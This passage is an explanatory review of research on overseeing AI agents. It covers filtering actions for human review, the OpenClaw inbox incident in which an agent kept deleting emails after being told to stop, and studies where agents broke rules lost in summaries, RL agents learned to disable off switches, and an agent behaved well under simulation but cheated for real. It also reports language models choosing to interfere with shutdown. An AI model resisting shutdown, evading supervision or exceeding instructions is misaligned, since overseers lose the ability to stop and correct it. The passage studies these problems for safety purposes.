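Bridgers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested a simpler way to divide the work. The task was to decide whether single sentences from real answers by Gemini models were factually accurate, using 1,918 sentences with trusted labels. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

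Where confidence was above 0.62, they kept the AI's verdict. The other 280 sentences went to people recruited online, and the majority vote decided.

| Who judged | The 280 uncertain sentences | All 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% correct | 87.7% correct |
| People alone | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| AI, with people shown evidence on the 280 | 84.5% | 91.3% |

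People were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences where its runs disagreed. Having people check only those sentences corrected about 30 more verdicts than it made wrong, and took about 15% of the effort of having them check everything. The researchers chose the cut-off partly because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the measured gain is probably a little too high, but a range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

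They then compared nine kinds of AI help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. On the 280 sentences, only showing people the search results with selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved individual accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

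Showing the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict together helped more when the AI was right, raising accuracy to about 85%. But when the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have alone, which researchers call over-reliance. Showing the verdict with a confidence score had the same effect. Search results without the selected quotations made no significant difference, and neither did two opposing AI arguments. Bridgers and colleagues suggest people may have ignored them.

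In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the work by confidence was still more accurate, at 90.3%, than either the AI or people alone. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, since people from earlier rounds could take part in the one that produced the higher figure. An employer who adopts such a system would have to keep testing whether it still makes people more accurate.

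*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reports a broader test with less encouraging results. The test used questions from nine datasets on specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and deception. The main comparison left out one dataset because the AI model, GPT-5-mini, got nearly everything in it right. On the other eight, GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and the majority vote of human raters scored 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between the humans and the model by confidence scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance.

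People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so sending exactly those questions to people could have raised accuracy by almost nine points over the AI alone. The AI's confidence differed too little between its right and wrong answers to identify them. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. People also had the most to offer on these questions. They slightly outscored the AI on one of the three deception datasets, and on two of them their errors overlapped with the AI's less than on other tasks.

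People over-relied on the AI here too. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point rise where it was wrong was not statistically significant. The raters were members of the public, and experts might have added more, especially on the specialist questions.

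In both studies, sorting by confidence worked only as well as the confidence score. An alternative is to sort by the kind of danger. In one of the deception datasets, Xu and colleagues found that people were good at spotting attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats. In another, people noticed signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. A filter could use these differences to estimate whether a person would notice a particular problem, but the study did not test such a filter.

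### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Developers face a similar choice when they pay for training labels, because a fixed budget might buy many quick judgements or a few careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice using models that are now old and small, on ordinary yes-or-no language tasks with known answers. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a less reliable one from a weaker model cost 10 cents. They trained a stronger model first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones.

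Buying only cheap labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, which bought too few good labels to teach the model much. Buying only good labels worked best with $1,024 or more, and a mixture worked best between about $256 and $512. In the mixture, cheap labels improved the model until adding more made little difference, and the good labels then improved it further. Averaged over three tasks, the best accuracy rose from 70% with a budget of $65 to 77% with $257 and 87% with $4,097.

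They also tried spending the good labels only on examples where the partly trained model was least certain. At $257 this gave 79% instead of 77%, a difference within the margin of error, and at larger budgets it gave no advantage. Larger models needed fewer good labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a set of exam questions with just ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. This suggests that good labels become better value as models improve, at least when the model can already answer the questions and only has to be trained on which question is being asked. These results don't show what to do when even careful reviewers get the answer wrong.

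### What the filter never sends

People see only what the filter sends them. In the example with 1,000 actions, the reviewer's records would show 20 flags and 4 catches a day, but not the 2 harmful actions that the filter let through.

One remedy is to check some unflagged actions at random, but this takes a lot of reviewer time for each miss it finds. If the reviewer moved 5 of the 20 daily reviews to unflagged actions, they would catch one fewer harmful action a day on average and find one of the filter's misses about every 200 days, because only 2 of the 980 unflagged actions are harmful and the reviewer spots half of the harmful actions they see. Testing the filter with planted harmful actions would be much faster, but it would only cover the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant.

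The filter may also be faulty or hostile. Kim and colleagues tested this by instructing some of their agents to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as the share of such agents grew, though their system stayed safer than two other multi-agent systems. The agents under review may also be getting harder to catch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are weakening.

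## Can people stop or redirect an agent in the middle of a task?

Spotting a harmful action does little good if nobody can stop it. Suppose the engineer who left an agent replacing a payment library wakes at two o'clock and sees on a phone that the agent is deleting customer records. The engineer could kill the process, which means ending the program from outside, for instance by switching off the computer. The engineer could also send the agent a message telling it to stop, or change its instructions, telling it to leave the records alone and carry on with the code.

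Killing the process stops the agent whatever the model was going to do next, but someone needs access to the machine. It may also leave work that the agent started still running. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through chat apps, can start background processes, and OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* gives a separate command for ending them. A job that the agent had started on a rented server would also continue. If the agent was converting a database, killing it could leave some records in the old format and others in the new one.

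If the software running the agent recognises a stop message, it ends the run without involving the model. Otherwise the message goes to the model, and the outcome depends on when the model reads it and how it responds. A changed instruction always goes to the model, which must also work out how much of its plan and finished work still fits.

### Where messages fail

An agent works in a loop. The model issues one or more commands, the software runs them, and the model reads the results before issuing more. A message that arrives while a command is running usually has to wait.

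OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes how that program currently handles messages sent while the agent is working. Suppose the model has asked for five deletion commands, and the engineer's message arrives while command two is running. If the commands run one after another, command two finishes and the software skips the other three. If they run in parallel, all five finish. If the model has instead written a single command that loops through the whole database, the message waits until the loop ends. Users can interrupt some, but not all, running commands with a "Send now" link. The documentation also warns that seeing a message in the chat does not mean the running agent has received it, and that asking the agent to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that it has stopped.

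Even when the model reads the message in time, it may stick to an outdated plan. By then it has opened pages, filled in forms and drawn conclusions based on the old request, and it has to find and correct each of these.

An agent can also lose an earlier instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the software typically has the model summarise the work so far, discards the original conversation and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything", the agent continues without it.

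Finally, the action may be irreversible. In a February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic had its model Claude classify almost a million actions by agents built on its models. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an overnight job of 600 actions would include about five irreversible ones, and stopping the agent would prevent only those it had not yet taken.

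### Summer Yue's inbox

An incident in February 2026 involved most of these failures. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, tried OpenClaw for weeks on a small "toy" inbox before using it on her real one. The account of what followed is her own, from posts and a screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduced.

Yue asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which Yue says the agent lost this instruction. The agent then began deleting old emails.

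At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended the run there, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

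The model may never have received Yue's messages, so the agent may not have been defying her. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a record of a later change to the code, shows that the program had previously recognised only the command "/stop" and messages consisting entirely of the word "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched, so the program would have handled them as ordinary messages. According to OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a related project's copy of documentation from January, ordinary messages were held by default until the current run was over. Unless Yue had changed that setting, her orders to stop would have been held too.

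PC Gamer (2026) quoted a reply on X pointing out that "stop" alone would have worked. The magazine found it odd that Yue had not tried this and suggested that the story might not be real. The code makes her account more believable because it shows that these messages would have failed, but it can't confirm that compaction removed the original instruction.

Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised all three of Yue's wordings. The documentation now lists 20 English stop phrases, and by default other messages reach the agent between steps instead of at the end of the run. But a stop phrase still has to be the whole message. "Stop deleting my emails" is not on the list, so it would go to the model like any other instruction.

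Exact matching can prevent a message like "stop using the old address" from ending a run that the user only wanted to adjust. But ending a run by mistake usually loses a few minutes, while missing a real order to stop can do a lot of damage if the agent can delete things. It would be better for such agents to halt on anything that resembles a stop message and then ask what the user meant.

The damage to Yue's inbox may have been temporary, because one command in the screenshot was meant to move emails to the trash, where mail services normally keep them for a while. Retellings have made the outcome sound worse. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", but Yue did not say that in the posts.

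A faster stop command would have limited the damage, but giving Yue's agent permission only to read emails would have prevented it, even after the agent lost the instruction. Foster recommends this kind of limit, which is set outside the agent.

### How often do summaries lose the rules?

Other tests suggest that what Yue described is common. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating: no copying the original program, no internet access, and no building on the original instead of writing new code. The rules appeared only in the opening message. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two.

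Losing information did not necessarily make agents worse at their tasks. For the two models with the largest context windows that the researchers could properly test, scores hardly changed with more frequent compaction. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but not a rule that appeared only in the conversation. A company that measures only how well its agents complete tasks could therefore miss the problem.

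They also examined real sessions between users and coding agents. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. An earlier test they cite used instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", which is almost the same as Yue's instruction. Compaction preserved these instructions about 17% of the time, although most of the models tested were open-weight and had smaller context windows.

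*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules that are lost when a conversation is compacted into a summary, using seven models and nine tasks. In one task, company policy forbade emails to outsiders, and the user later asked the agent to send one. With the full conversation available, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of cases. In a closer analysis of five of the models, they broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it.

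*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern with a larger effect. Agents broke no limits when the summary preserved them, but broke them 87% of the time when the summary left them out. The figure is probably higher because the experiment used four areas of work chosen for their tendency to produce violations.

Chen's results also suggest why an inbox is a difficult case. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Models often refuse dangerous requests because of their training, with or without a written rule. But deleting old emails is normal work for an assistant, so the agent's only reason to wait is the user's instruction.

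Chen told the software to write very short summaries, which made them more likely to leave out rules. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of rules kept rose from 23% to 88%. Violations did not increase when the rules were in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many programs keep out of compaction, but they did when the same rules were in a user's message, stored memory or the output of a tool.

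As a remedy, Chen tested copying the rules back into the conversation after every summary. This took about 47 tokens (roughly 35 words) and brought violations back to zero in the main experiment, though Chen also describes cases in which it fails. It adds so little text that developers have little reason not to do it. Somebody still has to decide which of a user's many remarks count as rules, and an instruction typed in passing is easy to miss.

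### Changing the request halfway through

An agent may receive every message and still not adapt to it. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) introduced InterruptBench, a test built from 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map service and a forum. For each task, they wrote an opening request that was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, and a later message that fixed it. They first ran the agent on the opening request alone and counted its actions. Then they replayed the first 60% of those actions, sent the later message, and let the agent continue.

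Of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5 did best. The table compares its success with and without the new message.

| Change to the request | With the message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A detail added | 55% | 13% |
| A mistake corrected | 54% | 2% |
| A condition removed | 52% | 30% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 44% on added details, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38%, and the three open-weight models scored between about 22% and 30%. The last row of the table suggests a flaw in the tasks. Zou and colleagues meant every message to be essential, but Opus got the right answer in 30% of those tasks without being told to drop the extra condition.

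Most successes came quickly. When the message added a detail, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions of receiving it, and 55% within 30. An agent that hasn't finished after ten actions is therefore unlikely to recover by itself, and its user might do better to stop it and start again.

In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, an art site in Pittsburgh. The agent could acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the map's search form, so that its answer described the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent edited the form and recalculated both routes before replying.

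We cannot tell from these success rates how much harm the interruption did, because the runs without the message also lacked the missing information, and Zou and colleagues do not report how often agents succeeded when they had the full request from the start. If Opus would have completed 60% of the tasks with the full request, the interruption lowered its success rate by about 5 points, but if it would have completed 90%, the drop was about 35 points. Instructions may be harder to follow when they arrive in pieces. In a further experiment, where three separate messages were needed to complete or correct the request, Opus succeeded in only 42% of tasks after receiving all three. But those tasks used different opening requests, so the comparison is loose.

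Zou and colleagues also varied the moment of the interruption. Opus scored 47% when the message came 20% of the way through the task and 55% to 57% when it came later, while Sonnet showed the opposite trend. They conclude that smaller models struggle more with late changes. However, their results for Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every site at three of the four moments, and Haiku's score at the 60% point contradicts its score elsewhere in the paper. This looks like a copying error, so the conclusion about smaller models needs checking.

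Developers have released stronger models since Opus 4.5, and these would probably score higher. InterruptBench also tests only changed requests and includes no instructions to stop. An agent that is bad at revising its plan might still be good at stopping when told to.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so users can also interrupt them while they reason. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested three kinds of interruption: demanding an immediate answer, telling the model to hurry, and changing the problem while the model was working on it.

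In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, some models kept reasoning inside the answer when told to answer immediately, which could make the answer up to ten times longer. A user who cuts the reasoning short may therefore save little time. When told to hurry, some models abandoned their reasoning at once and gave a worse answer, which the paper calls "panic". Panic caused over 90% of the new errors under time pressure. When the problem changed, about 80% of the errors came from "self-doubt", in which the model failed to check and use the new information. Both percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often models failed.

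Software has since shortened the wait in some cases. In September 2026, OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) announced that users with a suitable connection could correct OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it finished its response. When a correction arrives sooner, the model has less time to do damage by following an outdated plan, but it still has to revise the plan.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

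The evidence above comes from experiments and one accident. Anthropic's February study measured how people use Claude Code in practice. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

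Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with new users checking each action beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work, watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company argues that the rise in interruptions indicates "some form of active monitoring".

That is plausible, but users could interrupt more often without watching more closely. A user who is asked to approve every action can correct the agent by refusing a prompt. Without the prompts, the user can correct it only by interrupting. Longer turns would also raise the share of turns that are interrupted. If a user interrupts one action in 200, a turn of 10 actions has about a 5% chance of an interruption, and a turn of 19 actions has about a 9% chance. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that its default settings steer new users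 towards approvals.

People interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 5%, they were changing their requirements. Anthropic does not list preventing harm among the common reasons, although some corrections must have prevented it, so these figures do not show how often interruptions prevent harm.

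People have less reason to interrupt an agent when it makes fewer mistakes, so a high rate of interruption is not always a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About a third of all its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. These stops are useful because they can come before the action and do not depend on anyone watching. But Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. And when an agent stops only because the user told it to, as Yue's should have done, one bad summary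 can drop that instruction and remove the safeguard.

Experienced users have clearly changed how they supervise agents, but nobody has shown that the new way is better. They may not have lost much by giving up approval prompts, since the testers in Anthropic's later trial approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But those testers were prompted to decide, while people monitoring an agent have to notice the problem on their own and react before the next step. A fair test would plant dangerous commands in the work of monitored agents, then record how many people stepped in and whether they did so before the command ran.

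### The legal duty to provide a stop button

Anthropic advises governments to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than on whether they approve every action. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. An assistant that tidies its owner's inbox would not normally count as high-risk.

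The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but an amendment in July postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

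Under Article 14, the stop procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". An agent moving customer records might need to finish the current batch first, because stopping at once could leave some records in neither place. But if the agent is deleting those records by mistake, the longer it takes to stop, the more records it will delete. The article sets no time limit, so a provider has to decide in advance which steps the agent may finish after someone presses stop.

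## Would a trained agent learn to avoid being interrupted?

A stop button that works at first can fail later, because an agent that is still learning may learn to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions changed what it learned. In other settings, a robot might learn to disable the button or, if interruptions led to more reward, to provoke them.

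Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as an event in the world that the agent should learn about. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a policy that the overseer has chosen, such as "stop moving", with a set probability θ. The formula for this, which they call the interruption operator, is:

chance of an action = θ × (its chance under the overseer's policy) + (1 − θ) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

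The agent follows its own policy unless someone presses the button. Pressing it replaces the agent's action with probability θ, so a θ of 0.9 means the action is replaced nine times out of ten. θ has to start below 1, because an agent that always stops at the same place never learns what lies beyond it. It then rises towards 1 during training.

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, its own policy ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. More exactly, the gap in value between its policy and the best possible one has to shrink to zero over time. The warehouse robot would meet this definition if it still went outside whenever nobody stopped it. The definition assumes that the designers gave the agent the right reward, so it doesn't protect against a badly chosen goal.

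### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep an estimate, called Q, of the future reward that follows from each action in each situation. After every step, both move the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards a target, but they calculate the target differently:

- Q-learning: reward + discount × the highest Q available in the next situation
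- Sarsa: reward + discount × the Q of the action that actually comes next

The discount makes later rewards count for less. Suppose it is 0.9, and the agent can enter a corridor where an overseer stops it half the time. The agent gets no reward for entering. Once it is inside, continuing is worth 10 and being stopped is worth 0.

Q-learning uses the 10 whether or not the overseer steps in, so its target is always 0.9 × 10 = 9. Sarsa's target is 9 when the agent continues and 0 when the overseer stops it, so its estimate settles at about 4.5. If another route is worth 6, the Sarsa agent takes that route, while the Q-learning agent still takes the corridor. The Sarsa agent would also favour pressing a button that disabled the interruptions, as long as pressing it reduced its return by less than the 4.5 it would gain.

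Sarsa is easy to fix. Orseau and Armstrong's version, Safe Sarsa, computes the update target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the overseer imposed. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes the same fix as a corrective reward that cancels the interruption's effect on the update.

The proofs for both methods hold only in the long run, so an agent partway through training may still avoid interruptions. The proofs also assume a finite number of situations and an agent that keeps trying every action in all of them. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could build that agent, but the proof shows that intelligence alone does not make an agent resist interruption.

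Ignoring interruptions has drawbacks too. A company that shuts its robots down at two o'clock every night would want them to put down whatever they are carrying first, but a safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption is coming. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't dare brake when the car behind is too close, so that car learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely even though his own car still obeys every command. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that leaving the interrupted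 steps out of the training data solves the problem in their setting, provided the cars can detect interruptions.

### What the gridworld tests found

Developers usually train language models with policy gradients, a different family of methods that directly make the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues class policy gradients, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible without a modification.

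One experiment tested this in a gridworld, a small grid of cells that an agent moves through one step at a time. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 for every step. Its shortest path led through a cell where, half the time, an interruption held it in place until the episode ended. A slightly longer path crossed a button that switched the interruptions off. An agent that maximises reward will use the button, because it loses only a few points for the extra steps and avoids a 50% risk of missing out on the 50 points.

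A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to use the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. But a small programming choice can remove this guarantee. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after the researchers changed their code so that it learned from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent proposed.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which methods have this problem. Earlier researchers had blamed on-policy learning, in which an agent learns the value of the behaviour it is currently following, but Langlois and Everitt found a version of Sarsa that is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. The problem depends instead on the quantity a method maximises. A method that directly maximises total reward will take interruptions into account because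 they affect that total. In their repeat of the gridworld test, ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies, a method that searches for whichever policy scores highest, both learned to disable the off switch, while Q-learning and the other version of Sarsa did not.

In another test by Langlois and Everitt, an agent could earn 2 points by doing a real task honestly or 3 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A supervisor first simulated the agent. If it cheated in the simulation, the supervisor aborted the real task and the agent lost 3 points. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task. Q-learning produced one that tried to cheat in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent may be preferable, even though it earns less, because it shows the supervisor that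 the scoring is flawed.

These environments are tiny, but the same reasoning applies to a language model if people interrupt it during training, the interrupted runs score lower, and the model can do something that makes interruptions less likely. Training would then favour doing it. Some of this learning is welcome, since an agent that people stop from deleting a database should learn not to delete databases. But a low score doesn't distinguish the deletion from whatever allowed someone to notice it, so training could discourage either.

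Orseau and Armstrong warn that the simple remedy of throwing away interrupted runs can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose a risky shortcut works half the time, and people step in whenever it goes wrong. If developers discard those runs, every remaining example of the shortcut is a success, and the model learns to take it more often.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility works by keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an agent that has a reason to keep its off switch working. The agent tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, which bypasses the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

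Suppose the agent believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the agent waits, a person with perfect judgement allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The agent therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone and waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person judges perfectly, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

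Real reviewers are much less reliable. Suppose a person approves 97% of good actions and 86.4% of bad ones. The first figure is the rate at which Claude Code's users approve prompts, and the second is the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. The two rates come from different groups, and the payoffs are invented. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 20, or about 4.3. Its advantage over acting alone has fallen from 4 to 0.3, and even a small penalty for the delay would eliminate it.

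The advantage of waiting disappears when the reviewer is tired. If the person refuses only 5% of bad actions, as the testers did after fifty or more prompts, waiting is worth 3.96, slightly less than acting alone. With these payoffs, the agent should wait only if the person refuses bad actions more than twice as often as good ones. How interruptible such an agent is therefore depends on how reliable its overseer is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, and say that a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

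An agent's uncertainty also affects whether it waits for a person's decision. An agent that is sure an action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses something whenever the person might wrongly refuse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for an agent that infers what the person wants from the preferences they express. If the person's judgement is imperfect, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply maximise an agent's uncertainty, because it would then be too unsure of what people want to choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions available to the agent.

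Waiting for permission is not always best, even with a perfectly rational person, if each side knows something the other doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has file-deletion code written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. Code for the new version would crash a computer running the old one. If the assistant always waits for permission, a user with the old version always refuses, even when the code would have worked. The assistant can do better by sometimes going ahead without asking.

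Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note another limit. In their game, the off switch is the agent's only source of information about what the person wants. If the agent had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the agent already aims at what is good for the person, so it shows why such an agent would accept oversight but not how to train one.

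### Thornley's shutdown theorem

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley dropped that assumption and asked what happens when an agent has preferences of almost any kind. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the resulting theorem before criticising it. The agent faces a button that may shut it down. It can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely.

Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and it doesn't mind when probability moves between outcomes it values equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards. And it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

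Almost any preference between running and stopping gives an agent a reason to interfere with its shutdown button. An agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 4. If the chance of a press is 50% when the agent leaves the button alone, the expected value of leaving it alone is 7. Reducing the chance to 10% raises the expected value to 9.4, and increasing it to 90% lowers it to 4.6.

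### Training an agent to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents without such a preference. They would have preferences only between runs of the same length, a condition Thornley abbreviates to POST. Such an agent prefers a short run with three coins to a short run with one, and a long run with eleven coins to a long run with ten. But it has no preference between any short run and any long one.

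Having no preference between a short run and a long one is different from valuing them equally. If the agent valued three coins in a short run exactly as much as ten in a long run, an eleventh coin would make it prefer the long run. A POST agent would still have no preference. In practice, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. With some further conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls neutrality, which means that the agent never gives up anything it values to make a run longer or shorter.

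To train this behaviour, researchers have the agent play the same task many times and reduce the reward for run lengths it has already chosen often. The reward for a run is the share of the available coins the agent collects, multiplied by a factor that depends on its earlier choices. For example, suppose there are two possible lengths, the discount is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run four times in a row. Its reward for the next run would be multiplied by 0.81 if it chose the long run again and by about 1.23 if it chose the short one. Each attempt looks the same to the agent, so it cannot deliberately alternate between lengths. It scores best by choosing each length about half the time.

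Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first showed that this works for simple agents that collect coins in gridworlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then tried it on neural networks trained with two policy-gradient methods and on the small language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On new tasks, the language models chose short and long runs almost equally often and nearly always picked the best option of the chosen length. The gridworld agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 on both measures.

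They also gave the language models a harder test. In each of 500 written scenarios, a model could accept lower scores to make an early shutdown less likely. For example, a run might be equally likely to be short and score 4 or long and score 10, for an average of 7. By interfering, the model could raise the chance of a long run to 90%, but the scores would fall to 3 and 9. Its average would rise to 8.4, although it would do worse at either length. A model that maximises its expected score would interfere, while a neutral one would not.

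| Model | Average probability of interfering, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 30% |
| Llama | 42% | 23% |

The share of scenarios in which interfering was the model's most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. This is encouraging because the models were trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, while these scenarios involved probabilities. But a 30% chance of interfering is still far too high for a safety measure. Llama also became reluctant to affect the length of a run even when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths, so it had partly learned a cruder rule. And the models chose between labelled options rather than carrying out long tasks.

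One reader of the authors' write-up asked whether such an agent might create other agents that were not neutral. In reply, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST alone does not rule this out. The authors expect the risk to be manageable, because an agent that copies itself produces another neutral agent, and a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide its actions from people.

### Thorstad's objections

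Thorstad's June 2026 paper disputes the claim that it is hard to build capable agents that will shut down on request when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad argues that the theorems do not support this claim without further assumptions.

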